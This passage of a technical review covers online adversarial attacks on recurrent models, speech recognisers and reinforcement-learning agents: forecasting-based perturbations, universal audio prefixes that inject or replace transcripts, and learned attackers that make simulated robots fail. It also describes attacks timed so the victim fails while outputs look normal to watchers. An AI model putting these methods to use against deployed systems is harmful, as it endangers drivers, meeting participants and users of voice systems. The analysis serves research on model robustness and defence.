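Suppose a model reads two inputs and gives one output, $x_2x_1$. The attacker can change only $x_1$, by at most 0.1, and wants a large output. The second input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. If it will be $+1$, the attacker should raise $x_1$, and if it will be $-1$, the attacker should lower it. The right choice adds 0.1 to the output and the wrong one subtracts 0.1, so a forecast that is right with probability $p$ gains on average

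$$0.1p-0.1(1-p)=0.1(2p-1).$$

A perfect forecast gains the attacker 0.1, one that is right 75% of the time gains 0.05, and a coin toss gains nothing. The attacker knows the model exactly in all three cases, so any gain comes from the forecast. In the linear example with output $x_2-2x_1$, by contrast, the attacker could choose the best change to $x_1$ without knowing $x_2$.

Most models lie in between. Let the output be $(b+x_2)x_1$, where $b$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the attacker can read from the model. Without a forecast, an attacker who knows $b$ raises $x_1$ and gains $0.1b$ on average, because $x_2$ averages zero. An attacker who knows $x_2$ in advance gains $0.1(1+b)$ when it is $+1$ and $0.1(1-b)$ when it is $-1$, which averages to 0.1. A forecast therefore adds at most $0.1(1-b)$ to what the attacker gains from knowing the model alone.

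An attacker who trusts the forecast completely still gains $0.1(2p-1)$. With $b=0.4$, this exceeds the gain from ignoring the forecast only if the forecast is right more than 70% of the time. An attacker who weighs the forecast by its reliability gets the larger of the two gains.

The forecast also doesn't have to be exact, because the attacker only needs the sign of $b+x_2$. If $x_2$ could take any value, an inaccurate forecast of $x_2$ would work as well as a perfect one, as long as it gave the correct sign for $b+x_2$.

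### Planning many steps and committing one

Joe and colleagues call their forecasting method Predictive Attack. Before the stream begins, the attacker trains a generative model $Q$ on example streams to predict the next input from the inputs so far. At each time step $t$, the attack then does the following:

1. $Q$ predicts $x_{t+1}$, then uses that prediction to predict $x_{t+2}$, and continues for $K$ steps. $K$ is the lookahead.
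2. The attacker feeds the real $x_t$ and the $K$ predicted inputs to a private copy of the victim, starting from the victim's current hidden state, and adds up the losses.
3. PGD adjusts the current perturbation and the $K$ simulated later ones together to reduce this sum.
4. The attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the real input and passes it on. When $x_{t+1}$ arrives, the attacker makes a new plan.

The sum in the second step is

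$$\ell_t+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+K}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_i\big],$$

and because $Q$ is random, the attacker estimates the expectation by averaging over sampled futures. Control engineers use the same pattern of planning several steps, taking one and planning again, under the name of model predictive control. The simulated later perturbations are never sent, but they affect the choice of $\delta_t$, because a push that does little by itself may be worthwhile if the next few perturbations build on it.

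As a shortcut, Joe and colleagues' algorithm plans a single perturbation for each future step, which must suit all the sampled futures. The real attacker will see each input before altering it and can respond to it, so the plan underestimates what the attacker can do later.

In the experiments, PGD takes up to 100 steps, each 1.5% of the limit $\epsilon$. A perturbation that starts at zero can reach the limit in 67 steps, which leaves 33 for corrections. Every PGD step runs the victim forwards and backwards over $K+1$ inputs, so a longer lookahead takes longer to compute.

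The second method, IID (independent and identically distributed) Attack, removes the forecasting model. The attacker instead fills the simulated future with random draws from past inputs and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. On driving video, frames from unrelated stretches of road would follow the current one. This future is wrong in almost every detail, but the attacker can still use it to calculate how a perturbation travels through the hidden state. In the example with output $(b+x_2)x_1$, IID Attack would average over both values of $x_2$ and gain $0.1b$, which is the gain from knowing the model alone.

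### Six datasets with changing targets

Joe and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks. Most of the models they attacked were small networks with one LSTM layer, a recurrent layer with gates that control what information it keeps. The video model also had a convolutional network to process each frame.

| Dataset | Input at each step | Steps | Output at each step | Performance without attack | Lookahead |
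|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One column of a handwritten 3 or 8 | 28 | Which digit | 96% accuracy | 28 |
| FashionMNIST | One column of a clothing image | 28 | One of 10 types | 71% accuracy | 12 |
| Mortality | One hour of a patient's record | 48 | Whether the patient will die | AUC 0.86 | 48 |
| User | Acceleration in three directions | 50 | Which of 22 people | 61% accuracy | 10 |
| Udacity | One camera frame | 20 | Steering angle | Mean squared error 0.05 | 20 |
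| Energy | Sensor readings | 50 | Electricity use | Mean squared error 0.01 | 10 |

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The attacker's target changed during each sequence, switching between labels in the classification tasks and between high and low values in the regression tasks. A changing target makes planning more important, because a hidden state that suits the current target may be a bad starting point for the next. Joe and colleagues measured the share of time steps at which the victim gave the target label in classification, and the squared distance between its output and the target value in regression.

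At the largest perturbation size in each plot, Predictive Attack reached on average 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success and 138% of the greedy attack's. IID Attack reached 93% of Predictive Attack's success. On a scale where the clairvoyant attack scores 100, Predictive Attack scores 98, IID Attack about 91 and the greedy attack about 71. These scores are rough because averages of ratios do not multiply exactly. Of the 29 points between the greedy and clairvoyant attacks, simulating the victim on random inputs adds about 20, using forecast inputs instead adds about 7, and using the real future inputs adds about 2.

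IID Attack came closest to Predictive Attack on the hospital data. Joe and colleagues suggest that the mortality model relies heavily on its hidden state, because a patient's current condition may depend on what happened several hours earlier.

The averages cover only the classification tasks, because they measure the success rate for target labels, which steering and electricity use don't have. For those two tasks, Joe and colleagues show examples in which the victim's output follows the target much more closely under Predictive Attack than under the greedy attack.

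The averages also cover only the largest perturbations. Inputs range from 0 to 1, and some of the plots go up to $\epsilon=0.6$, enough to turn a dark pixel bright. An attacker allowed such large changes can often make up for a bad forecast at the next step. Under a tighter limit, knowing the actual future inputs might help by more than two points.

The clairvoyant score comes from PGD and isn't a proven maximum, so the comparison does not establish that Predictive Attack does 98% of the greatest possible damage. This limitation matters less here than in Xie and colleagues' comparison, where a trained generator competed with PGD, because Joe and colleagues used the same kind of optimiser throughout. Their comparison therefore gives a fair idea of how much the missing information would have helped that optimiser.

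### How far ahead to look

A longer lookahead lets the attacker account for more of a perturbation's later effects, but the forecast gets worse with each step because $Q$ builds on its own predictions. Joe and colleagues found that on four of the datasets, success rose with lookahead up to a certain length and then fell. They attribute the fall to planning against wrong inputs. In the $b=0.4$ example, too, trusting a forecast is worse than ignoring it once the forecast is right less than 70% of the time.

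The lookahead also has to be computed in the time available. To reach 90% of its full strength, Predictive Attack needed 0.03 seconds per step on the hospital data, where new inputs arrive every hour, and 0.05 seconds on the electricity data, where they arrive every ten minutes. An attacker would have time for a far larger search in both cases. On the driving video, it needed 0.25 seconds per step, which is about eight camera frames. A test clip has only 20 frames and lasts 0.67 seconds, so an attacker who could not hold frames back would lose about 40% of the clip before the first perturbation was ready. The attacker could forecast those eight frames as well, but the plan would then start from a forecast instead of a real frame.

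Because the driving clips are recordings, a changed steering angle does not affect later frames. In a moving car it changes what the camera sees next, so the attacker has to forecast the effects of the attack as well as the road. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) accounts for these effects. Its attacker cannot see the real controller's internals, so it trains a substitute on recorded demonstrations. A second model, trained on the same recordings, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action the substitute would choose after seeing the perturbed observation. The attacker uses gradients through both models to choose the perturbation, and starts a new search at each control step. The attack looks only one step ahead, so forecast errors do not accumulate, but it cannot plan for later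 steps.

### Attacks timed for a moment

An attacker who simulates the future can also choose when to make the victim fail. Joe and colleagues define a time-window attack, which aims for wrong outputs only between steps $a$ and $b$. Inside the window, the loss measures the distance from the attacker's target with weight 1. Outside it, the loss measures the distance from the correct output with a positive weight $\tau$, so the attacker tries to keep the victim accurate there. They suggest this attack for cases where an error does more harm at certain times, or where someone is watching the output at other times.

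A greedy attacker handles this goal badly because it only helps the victim to be accurate before step $a$, and doesn't start trying to cause wrong outputs until the window opens. With enough lookahead, an attacker can use the earlier steps to move the hidden state towards a point from which the victim will fail, while the outputs still look normal.

Their surprise attack aims for a sudden error instead of a steady one. With $\ell_i$ now the error at step $i$ relative to the correct output, it maximises

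$$\max_j \ell_j-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ell_i.$$

Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 score zero, while errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4 have the same average but score 3. Joe and colleagues argue that a driver can react to a gradual change in steering but may not have time to react to an abrupt one. Past errors affect the attacker's decision under this objective, because the attacker has to decide whether the largest error so far is big enough or whether to create a larger one later. If the objective were a plain sum, past errors would be constants that the attacker could ignore.

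### Predicting the perturbation instead of the sound

Predictive Attack would be difficult to run on live speech. A microphone delivers at least 16,000 numbers a second, and many different sounds could follow any moment. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, concluded that generating future speech to attack it was infeasible. They instead trained a network to predict the perturbation directly. It takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of noise, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. The process then repeats with newer speech. They intend it to protect against eavesdropping devices, but technically it is an attack on the speech recogniser.

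Training adds the network's output to the real speech that followed, then uses gradient steps to change the network's weights so that the recogniser's loss increases. The same two seconds can lead to many continuations, so the network learns a noise that works reasonably well across them. In the two-input example, such a network would learn to weight its implicit forecast of $x_2$ by how reliable that forecast is, without producing an explicit guess.

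Chiquier and colleagues tested the attack on DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser, and limited the perturbation to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude. The error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

| Attack on DeepSpeech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise at the same limit | 12.8% |
| White noise at about 12 times the limit | 47.1% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% |
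| Predicted perturbation | 80.2% |
| Offline PGD | 100.9% |

The predicted perturbation achieved 77% of the increase that offline PGD did, while PGD on past speech achieved 10%. The 10% figure overstates how well PGD on past speech would work in real time, because PGD needed more than three seconds to process two seconds of speech and the test left out that delay. The trained network needed 0.014 seconds. But offline PGD ran for only ten steps, so a stronger offline attack might have widened the gap between it and the predicted perturbation.

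To test whether the network responds to the speech it hears, Chiquier and colleagues played each recording with noise the network had produced for a different speaker. The word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so about two thirds of the attack's effect depended on the network hearing the recording it was attacking. The swap changed both the voice and the words, so this result alone cannot show that the network anticipates the words. It might adapt mainly to the speaker's pitch and rhythm.

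A timing test gives some evidence that the network anticipates coming inputs. When Chiquier and colleagues played the noise later than the network had been trained for, the attack weakened by more than the shorter period of noise could explain. The drop was moderate, and part of it may come from using the network at delays it was not trained on. Long words were also easier to disrupt than short ones, and very common words such as "the" were the hardest. The researchers suggest that long words have more structure over time for the network to predict.

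What the attacker has to predict depends on the output under attack. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar predictive network to protect live speech from voice cloning. Its noise makes cloning software identify the speaker as someone else. The network has no earlier speech to predict from at the start, so a universal perturbation protects the first words.

A speaker's identity stays the same between sentences, so protecting a speaker's voice requires much less forecasting than disrupting a transcript. *SafeSpeech* (2025) computes a perturbation from one sample of a speaker and reuses it on that speaker's other samples. For continuous protection of live speech, it reports an average preparation time of 14 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for VSMask.

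### A language model guesses the next words

Speech is easier to predict as text than as sound. After "thank you very", the next word is probably "much", whatever the speaker's voice. Xie and colleagues used this in Semantic Gambit, the online attack compared earlier with offline PGD. The victim model, Wav2Vec 2.0, transcribes the speech heard so far, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens (words or parts of words), about as many as people say in three seconds. The generator that combines this text with the sound has about 7.3 million parameters.

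Joe and colleagues used their forecast to simulate the victim and optimise a perturbation against that simulation. Semantic Gambit gives the forecast to a trained network only as an extra input, and the network may use it in any way that increased the victim's loss during training.

With one second of speech and no delay, the attack raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.63%. The baseline, a reimplementation of Chiquier and colleagues' design, reached 12.23% in the same test, hence the claim that the new attack is three times as strong. Xie and colleagues also trained their generator on sound alone, with the text input set to zero, and it reached 15.15%. The new generator therefore accounts for about 3 points of the improvement over the baseline, and the text for about 20.

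An attacker with their hardware could not have achieved this result, however, because the language model needs more than half a second for its guess. Averaging their results over the four lengths of speech heard gives these word error rates:

| Delay | Reimplemented baseline | New generator, sound only | Sound, transcript and guess | Sound, transcript and actual next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
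| 0 s | 6.1% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.5 s | 5.0% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| 1 s | 6.4% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

With a one-second delay, Semantic Gambit was still more than twice as strong as the baseline, but most of that advantage came from the new generator. The text added less than 3 points on average.

The sound-only generator also doesn't need to wait for a language model. It produces its noise in a few milliseconds, so an attacker could use it with a half-second delay, at which it averaged 17.1%. Semantic Gambit averaged 17.0% with the one-second delay it requires. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from slightly different sets of recordings and from different parts of each recording. On this evidence, the delay caused by forecasting cancelled out the benefit of the forecast. Xie and colleagues note that a smaller language model or faster software would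 shorten the delay, and the results without delay indicate how much an attacker might gain from that.

Differences of a few points may also be due to chance in training. Xie and colleagues gave the same text to four versions of the generator. With two seconds of speech and a one-second delay, the versions' error rates ranged from 14.70% to 28.28%, and no version was always best. The study used one fixed random seed, and its confidence intervals cover variation between recordings but not between training runs.

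### Whether the guess has to be right

Xie and colleagues conclude that the guessed text helps even if it does not match what the speaker goes on to say. They base this on the control that replaced the guess with the actual next words. This weakened the attack in every test with no delay or a half-second delay, but strengthened it in three of the four tests with a one-second delay. The differences are about as large as those between versions of the generator.

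Neither control isolates the effect of predicting the coming speech. Removing the text takes away both the transcript of the speech already heard and the language model's continuation, so the transcript alone might account for much of the gain. Testing a version with only the transcript would show whether it does, and that version would run in about 10 milliseconds. Another useful control would be to use text from an unrelated recording, much as IID Attack uses random inputs. If the attack worked nearly as well with unrelated text, its strength would come from the generator's training and not from any knowledge of the coming speech.

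The advantage of the text also shrank as the attacker heard more speech. Without delay, the text added 20.5 points after one second but only 0.7 after four seconds, although a longer transcript should make the next words easier to guess. Xie and colleagues changed the generator in two ways to find the cause, but the effect remained. Part of the overall decline may come from the test. Longer prefixes require longer recordings, so three seconds of noise cover a smaller share of each recording, while the error rate counts every word. This can't be the full explanation, because the sound-only generator was tested on the same recordings and did not decline.

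### The baseline and the choice of victim

The threefold figure is not a fully direct comparison with Chiquier and colleagues' original attack, which produced noise in half-second pieces and took in new speech before each one. Xie and colleagues made the design cover three seconds from a single prefix, as in their own attack, and changed the limit on the noise. Under these conditions, the design barely worked in some tests. With two seconds of speech and no delay, it reached 2.16%, compared with 2.02% without an attack.

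In the original study, by contrast, noise from the network trained on DeepSpeech raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a model it had never trained on, from 3.8% to 28.0%. That noise continued through the rest of the recording, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable. The threefold gain applies to the 2021 design under Xie and colleagues' timing, and a test that let both attacks keep receiving audio could give a different ratio.

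The researchers also added the noise to recordings in software and did not test it through a loudspeaker. To meet the 20-decibel limit exactly, they scaled each perturbation to the loudness of the speech it would cover, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Estimating it from the speech already heard would have changed the signal-to-noise ratio by a median of 1.3 decibels, and by at least 3.4 decibels in a tenth of cases, so this is a minor problem.

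The choice of victim model made a larger difference. Noise trained against Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a similar recogniser, from about 2% to as much as 19.05%. Whisper-small produces text word by word and uses up to 30 seconds of surrounding sound. Its error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% measured on clean speech under every version of the attack, even when the generator was given the actual next words. For an attacker without access to Whisper, the obstacle was finding noise that transferred to it, rather than forecasting the speech.

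## Can the attack be prepared before the stream begins?

Forecasting attacks do their heavy computation while the stream is running, which made them too slow for driving video and greatly reduced the advantage of the attack on speech. An attacker can instead do the computation beforehand and leave only a quick calculation, or none, for the live stream. Researchers have trained networks to copy an offline attack, trained attackers by trial and error against the victim, and prepared a single sound that works on almost any speech. In its first test, copying was about half as successful as the offline attack. Trial and error produced very strong attacks on simulated robots. The single sound worked well because the attacker wanted much the same result whatever the speaker said.

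### Copying an offline attack

Gong and colleagues first describe the live attack as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The attacker hears part of a voice command, adds some noise, hears more and continues. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 if the victim's label has changed, minus a penalty for the size of the noise. With a single late reward, it is hard to tell which choices helped. The attacker also cannot measure progress before then, because a classifier's output for half a word is unreliable.

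They therefore used imitation learning. An offline attack, which they call the expert, first finds a perturbation for each of many recordings. Each recording then provides a series of training examples. Each example pairs the sound up to some moment with the expert's choice, which was based on the whole recording. A recurrent network learns to predict that choice from the partial sound.

The victim recognised ten words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second clips, with an accuracy of 88.7%. The attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise and chose only when to emit them. The expert chose the times by differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. This search needs the victim's confidence scores but no gradients. With 10 candidates and 75 rounds, it queried the victim roughly 750 times per clip, and Gong and colleagues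 ran it on more than 20,000 clips. The trained network needed no queries. Every hundredth of a second, it updated its estimate of the five best times, and it emitted a burst as soon as the estimated time had come or passed.

At the loudest setting, the live attack changed the label of 43.5% of clips, compared with 90.5% for the expert. At most noise levels, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the expert's. It did almost as well on clips that neither the victim nor the attacker had trained on, changing the label of up to 42.2% of them. Gong and colleagues added the noise to the recordings digitally and did not model how sound fades and distorts in a room, so these figures do not establish how well the attack would work through a loudspeaker.

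### Why the copy was weaker

The network could fall short of the expert because it had heard less of the command or because it had learned the expert's choices badly. To separate these causes, Gong and colleagues measured how far the network's timing was from the expert's. The average gap was 0.1135 seconds in live use and 0.1091 seconds when the network had heard the complete clip. Hearing the whole clip reduced the gap by only about 4%, which suggests that imperfect imitation was the main cause.

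One source of this error is the training method. The network was trained to minimise the squared difference between its times and the expert's, which is smallest when it predicts the average of the expert's choices. Suppose a burst works equally well at 0.2 or 0.8 seconds, and the expert's random search picks each half the time. The network will then learn to predict 0.5 seconds, where the burst may do nothing, and receiving more of the word does not help. Gong and colleagues found that the expert's choices for the same clip did vary with the random seed. The noise-predicting network that Chiquier and colleagues built for speech avoids this problem because it trains directly on the victim's loss instead of copying an expert.

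The timing figures may still understate the effect of missing data. A network that predicts poorly from the whole clip gains little from receiving more of it, so a more accurate network might show a larger difference between live and complete input. Timing error is also an indirect measure. A more direct test would place the bursts at the times the network predicted from the whole clip and count how many labels changed.

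The study also doesn't show how much the attack gained from processing the speech as it arrived. Before any speech arrives, the network already outputs a guess that is similar for every clip. An attacker who always used the five times in that guess would be using a fixed perturbation, and its success rate would give a baseline for the live attack. Gong and colleagues found that the attack clearly beat random noise, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the network learned about the victim in general from the effect of responding to each command.

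An attacker that copies the expert's plan also cannot recover from mistakes. If the first burst comes too early, the best times for the remaining four may change, but the training examples contain only the expert's original five times. Gong and colleagues suggest more advanced imitation methods that would let the attacker correct its plan.

Joe and colleagues later reimplemented the imitation attack and compared it with their forecasting attack at making the victim's last output wrong. Across their datasets, imitation achieved between 24% and 94% of the expert's performance, and forecasting between 88% and 100%. Gong and colleagues' own result of 48% falls within the imitation range. The forecasting attack did not know the future inputs either, so missing data alone cannot explain imitation's large losses. Forecasting had the advantage of optimising each perturbation on the live stream, but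 Joe and colleagues still recommend imitation for an attacker who has to act fast.

### The attack as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is not limited to the expert's level, which imitation can only approach. It is easier when the attacker gets a reward at every step. This happens when the victim is an agent, a control program that earns points for doing its task, because every point the agent loses is a gain for the attacker.

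The theory uses the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. An attack on observations does not change the true state but shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$ around the true one. The agent chooses its action by its policy $\pi_v(a\mid\hat s)$, while the reward and next state still depend on the true state $s$.

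Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that the attacker then faces a Markov decision process too. The attacker's action is the choice of $\hat s$, and the probability of the next state is

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi_v(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

An attacker who wants to minimise the agent's reward receives

$$\bar R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi_v(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a).$$

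Both formulas depend only on $s$ and $\hat s$, as the definition requires. The victim is in effect part of the attacker's environment, so its policy has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the same false observation could have a different effect later.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process and derived an equation for the best attack. Let $V(s)$ be the reward that the agent will still collect from state $s$ if the attacker plays as well as possible from then on. With the reward written as above,

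$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi_v(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The attacker can start from any guess for $V$, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error at least by the factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 rounds.

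The solution gives one best false observation for each state, whenever that state occurs. An attacker who can solve the equation can therefore work out the whole attack in advance and look up the answer at each step. The attacker doesn't need to forecast during the run, because $V$ already averages over everything that might follow. The resulting attack is the best online attack in such an environment, though a clairvoyant attacker who knew how chance events would turn out could still do better.

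A small example shows how this differs from a greedy attack. Suppose the true observation leads the agent to earn 1 point now and 2 points later, whatever the attacker does afterwards. A false observation leads it to earn 2 points now and nothing later. A greedy attacker, who minimises the current reward, leaves the observation alone, and the agent earns 3 points. If later points count in full, the totals in the equation are $1+2$ for the true observation and $2+0$ for the false one, so the best attacker shows the false observation and the agent earns 2 points.

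The derivation assumes that the agent reacts only to its current observation. If the agent is recurrent, the derivation still applies when the attacker includes the hidden state in $s$, because the false observation and the old hidden state together determine the new one. For speech, the state would also have to contain everything heard so far that helps predict what comes next. The principle still holds, but the attacker can no longer list all the states.

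Size is already a problem for much simpler victims. If the agent sees a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, there are $256^{4096}$ possible images. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the theory to attackers who can alter an agent's actions as well as its observations. It proves that these attackers can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the decision process, but for images that size is astronomically large. The paper also shows that the attacker can compute the best attack efficiently if both the environment and the victim's policy are linear, much as Chen and Zhu's attacker could with the linear quadratic regulator.

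### Attackers trained by trial and error

For larger problems, the attacker replaces the table with a neural network and trains it on many runs of the victim. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to four simulated robots. At each step, the attacker's network took the robot's true state as input and output a change, which the program cut back to the allowed size. The attacker's reward was the negative of the robot's, and a standard training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the network to increase it. The attacker had to run the victim many times and see its rewards, but did not need its gradients.

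The table gives the robots' average reward over 50 runs. The robots had learned to walk or run with PPO, without any training against attacks.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Agent's own critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
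| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

MAD is a greedy attack designed to change the current action as much as possible. Robust Sarsa first trains its own estimate of the agent's future reward and uses it to choose perturbations. Under Robust Sarsa, the last two robots hardly moved forward. The learned attacker made them run backwards, so their rewards were negative.

The critic-based attack did worse than random noise on two robots. It relies on the agent's own estimate of future reward, and Russo and Proutiere had pointed out that such attacks are flawed because the estimate doesn't account for later interference. An attacker who will keep interfering needs values that do, such as $V$ in the equation above.

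These results may slightly overstate how strong the learned attacker is. Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for it and for Robust Sarsa and reported the most damaging one, while most of the simpler attacks had few settings to tune. On Hopper and Walker2d, the difference between the two strongest attacks was smaller than the spread between runs under Robust Sarsa. Zhang and colleagues call their attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because the theory guarantees that a best attack exists, but not that training a neural network will find it.

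Some victims in the same study had a recurrent layer and so could compare each observation with earlier ones, but memory alone did not protect them. Under the strongest of six attacks, the recurrent Ant agent's reward fell from 5696 to −513, and the recurrent HalfCheetah agent's fell from 5609 to −886.

Learning to choose every number in a large observation is difficult, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) argues that training a single attacker for the whole task can become intractable when the state space is large. It therefore splits the work between two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides in which direction to push the agent's choice of action. An "actor" then computes, at each step, an observation that pushes it that way. A robot with thousands of pixels as input may have only a few joints to move, so the director has a much smaller problem to learn,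 but the actor's computation has to be done during the live run.

Trial and error also requires many runs against the victim or a good simulation of it. Few real systems would allow this, and the attacker would have to retrain if the owner updated the victim's policy. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* avoids such runs. It trains substitute models on recordings, which can come from a different controller, and never queries the victim or receives feedback on whether an attack worked. However, it still has to search for each perturbation during the live run.

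### One sound for any speech

An attacker can also finish the computation in advance and play the same perturbation every time. *GhostPrefix* does this with a sound about one second long, played before the speech. The attacker knows the recogniser's architecture and weights while preparing the sound, but doesn't know during the attack who will speak, what they will say or exactly when they will start. The attacker can only play the sound through an ordinary loudspeaker or feed it into the audio of an online meeting.

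The preparation looks for one prefix $p$ that works on average over many recordings $x$:

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(p\oplus x),\,y(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $p\oplus x$ is the prefix followed by the speech, and $y(x)$ is the transcript the attacker wants. In the first version of the attack, that transcript is a phrase the attacker chooses, followed by the correct transcript. In the second, it is one fixed sentence that replaces everything the speaker says. A third version has no target transcript and is designed to make the recogniser's internal representation of the speech as different as possible from normal.

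A prefix, a sound that ends before the speech starts, can affect the transcript because many recognisers write one word at a time and base each word partly on the words already written. A prefix that controls the first words can therefore influence the rest. To replace a transcript, the prefix makes the recogniser write the attacker's sentence and then the end-of-transcript marker, so the recogniser stops before transcribing the speech. Other recognisers label each short stretch of sound separately, so a prefix affects mostly its own part of the transcript. *GhostPrefix* tested these recognisers only with the attack that adds a phrase.

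The study prepared a separate prefix for each recogniser and goal, and tested 13 open-source models on recordings not used to prepare the prefixes. Each range below covers the models in one family. For the added phrase, error rates compare the rest of the transcript with the recogniser's normal output.

| Recognisers | How they write | Phrase added | Errors in the rest | Transcript replaced | Error rate, no target |
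|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (3 models) | Sound by sound | 94–99.9% | 1–4% | – | – |
| OmniASR-CTC (2) | Sound by sound | 99.6–99.8% | 2–4% | – | – |
| OmniASR-LLM (2) | Word by word | 99.9–100% | 2% | 91–92% | 151–181% |
| Whisper (6) | Word by word | 92–99.7% | 10–21% | 84–99.6% | 100–103% |

*GhostPrefix* describes the transcript after the added phrase as largely unchanged. This holds for most of the models, but on Whisper between a tenth and a fifth of the remaining words changed, which a reader might notice. In the untargeted attack, Whisper's error rates are very close to 100%, the value an empty transcript would give. The prefix may therefore have caused Whisper to return an empty transcript more often than one with the wrong words.

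The researchers also played the prefixes through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car, against three of the models. The prefix added a phrase in 91.5% of attempts on average and replaced the transcript in 89.5%. Success was lowest in a moving car, at 73% to 83%. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood only 10 or 20 centimetres from the recording laptop, and the speech came from two recordings repeated many times. A further test with five people speaking freely is better evidence that the attack works on unseen speech, but it covered only one small Whisper model.

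### What a fixed attack gives up

The prefix does not have to line up with particular words, but its timing still matters. In the live test, the attacker played it as someone began to speak or during a pause. This takes far less precision than adding noise on top of a word, and a person can do it with a remote control, but they have to listen to the conversation.

The prefixes are "universal" across different speech, but each targets one known recogniser, so the results leave open how well the attack would work against a commercial system with secret weights. One demonstration suggests that such an attack could be difficult. The researchers attacked a Whisper-based voice assistant while Zoom's transcription service ran alongside it. The attacker's phrase appeared in the assistant's transcript, but Zoom's contained only the speaker's question. *GhostPrefix* presents this as evidence that the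 sound does not resemble a spoken command to human listeners, but it equally suggests that the prefix did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. The study also used only English speech and tested the effects on other software in only two case studies.

Twenty listeners, who believed they were rating everyday sounds, gave the prefixes 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real recordings.

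Against the recognisers it targets, an attacker could gain little by hearing the speech first, because the same prefix already works on most recordings. If one prefix replaces the transcript of 99% of recordings, an attacker who knew the speech in advance and prepared a different prefix for every recording could add at most one percentage point. On the eight models in that test, the room for improvement was between 0.4 and 16 points.

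A fixed perturbation loses more effectiveness when the best change depends on the input. In Jin and colleagues' tests on surgical robots, a single perturbation that had to work across a whole dataset of images and actions did less damage in most cases than PGD on each image.

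## How does online gradient descent produce an attack, and what does its regret bound promise?

An attacker who prepares in advance needs recordings that resemble the live stream, or a victim model to practise on. An attacker with neither can start from any perturbation and improve it while the stream runs. The standard method is online gradient descent (OGD), which has a performance guarantee that holds for every stream. But the guarantee compares the attacker with the best single perturbation for that stream, and on some streams no single perturbation achieves anything.

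### One gradient step after each commitment

Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use at one step, and let $q_t(\delta)$ be the gain from using $\delta$ at step $t$. Each step of the attack has three parts:

1. The attacker commits $\delta_t$.
2. The attacker learns the gradient $g_t=\nabla q_t(\delta_t)$, which gives the direction that would have increased the gain.
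3. The attacker takes one step in that direction and returns to the allowed set: $\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal K}(\delta_t+\eta g_t)$.

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The method is called "descent" because textbooks usually minimise a loss, which is the same as maximising its negative.

The OGD formula looks like PGD's, but OGD takes one step per input and puts every intermediate perturbation into the live stream, whereas PGD takes many steps on one input and commits only the last result. Poor early perturbations therefore reduce the attacker's gain. OGD can exploit only what successive inputs have in common, while PGD can fit a perturbation to one particular input. An attacker using OGD is in effect training a universal perturbation during the attack.

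A white-box attacker who intercepts each input before the victim receives it can calculate a perturbation's gain in advance, so they don't need OGD. An attacker who plays noise through a loudspeaker learns its effect only afterward, as does one who cannot inspect the victim and sees only a score for each output. OGD may also suit an interceptor with little computing time, because it needs only one gradient per input.

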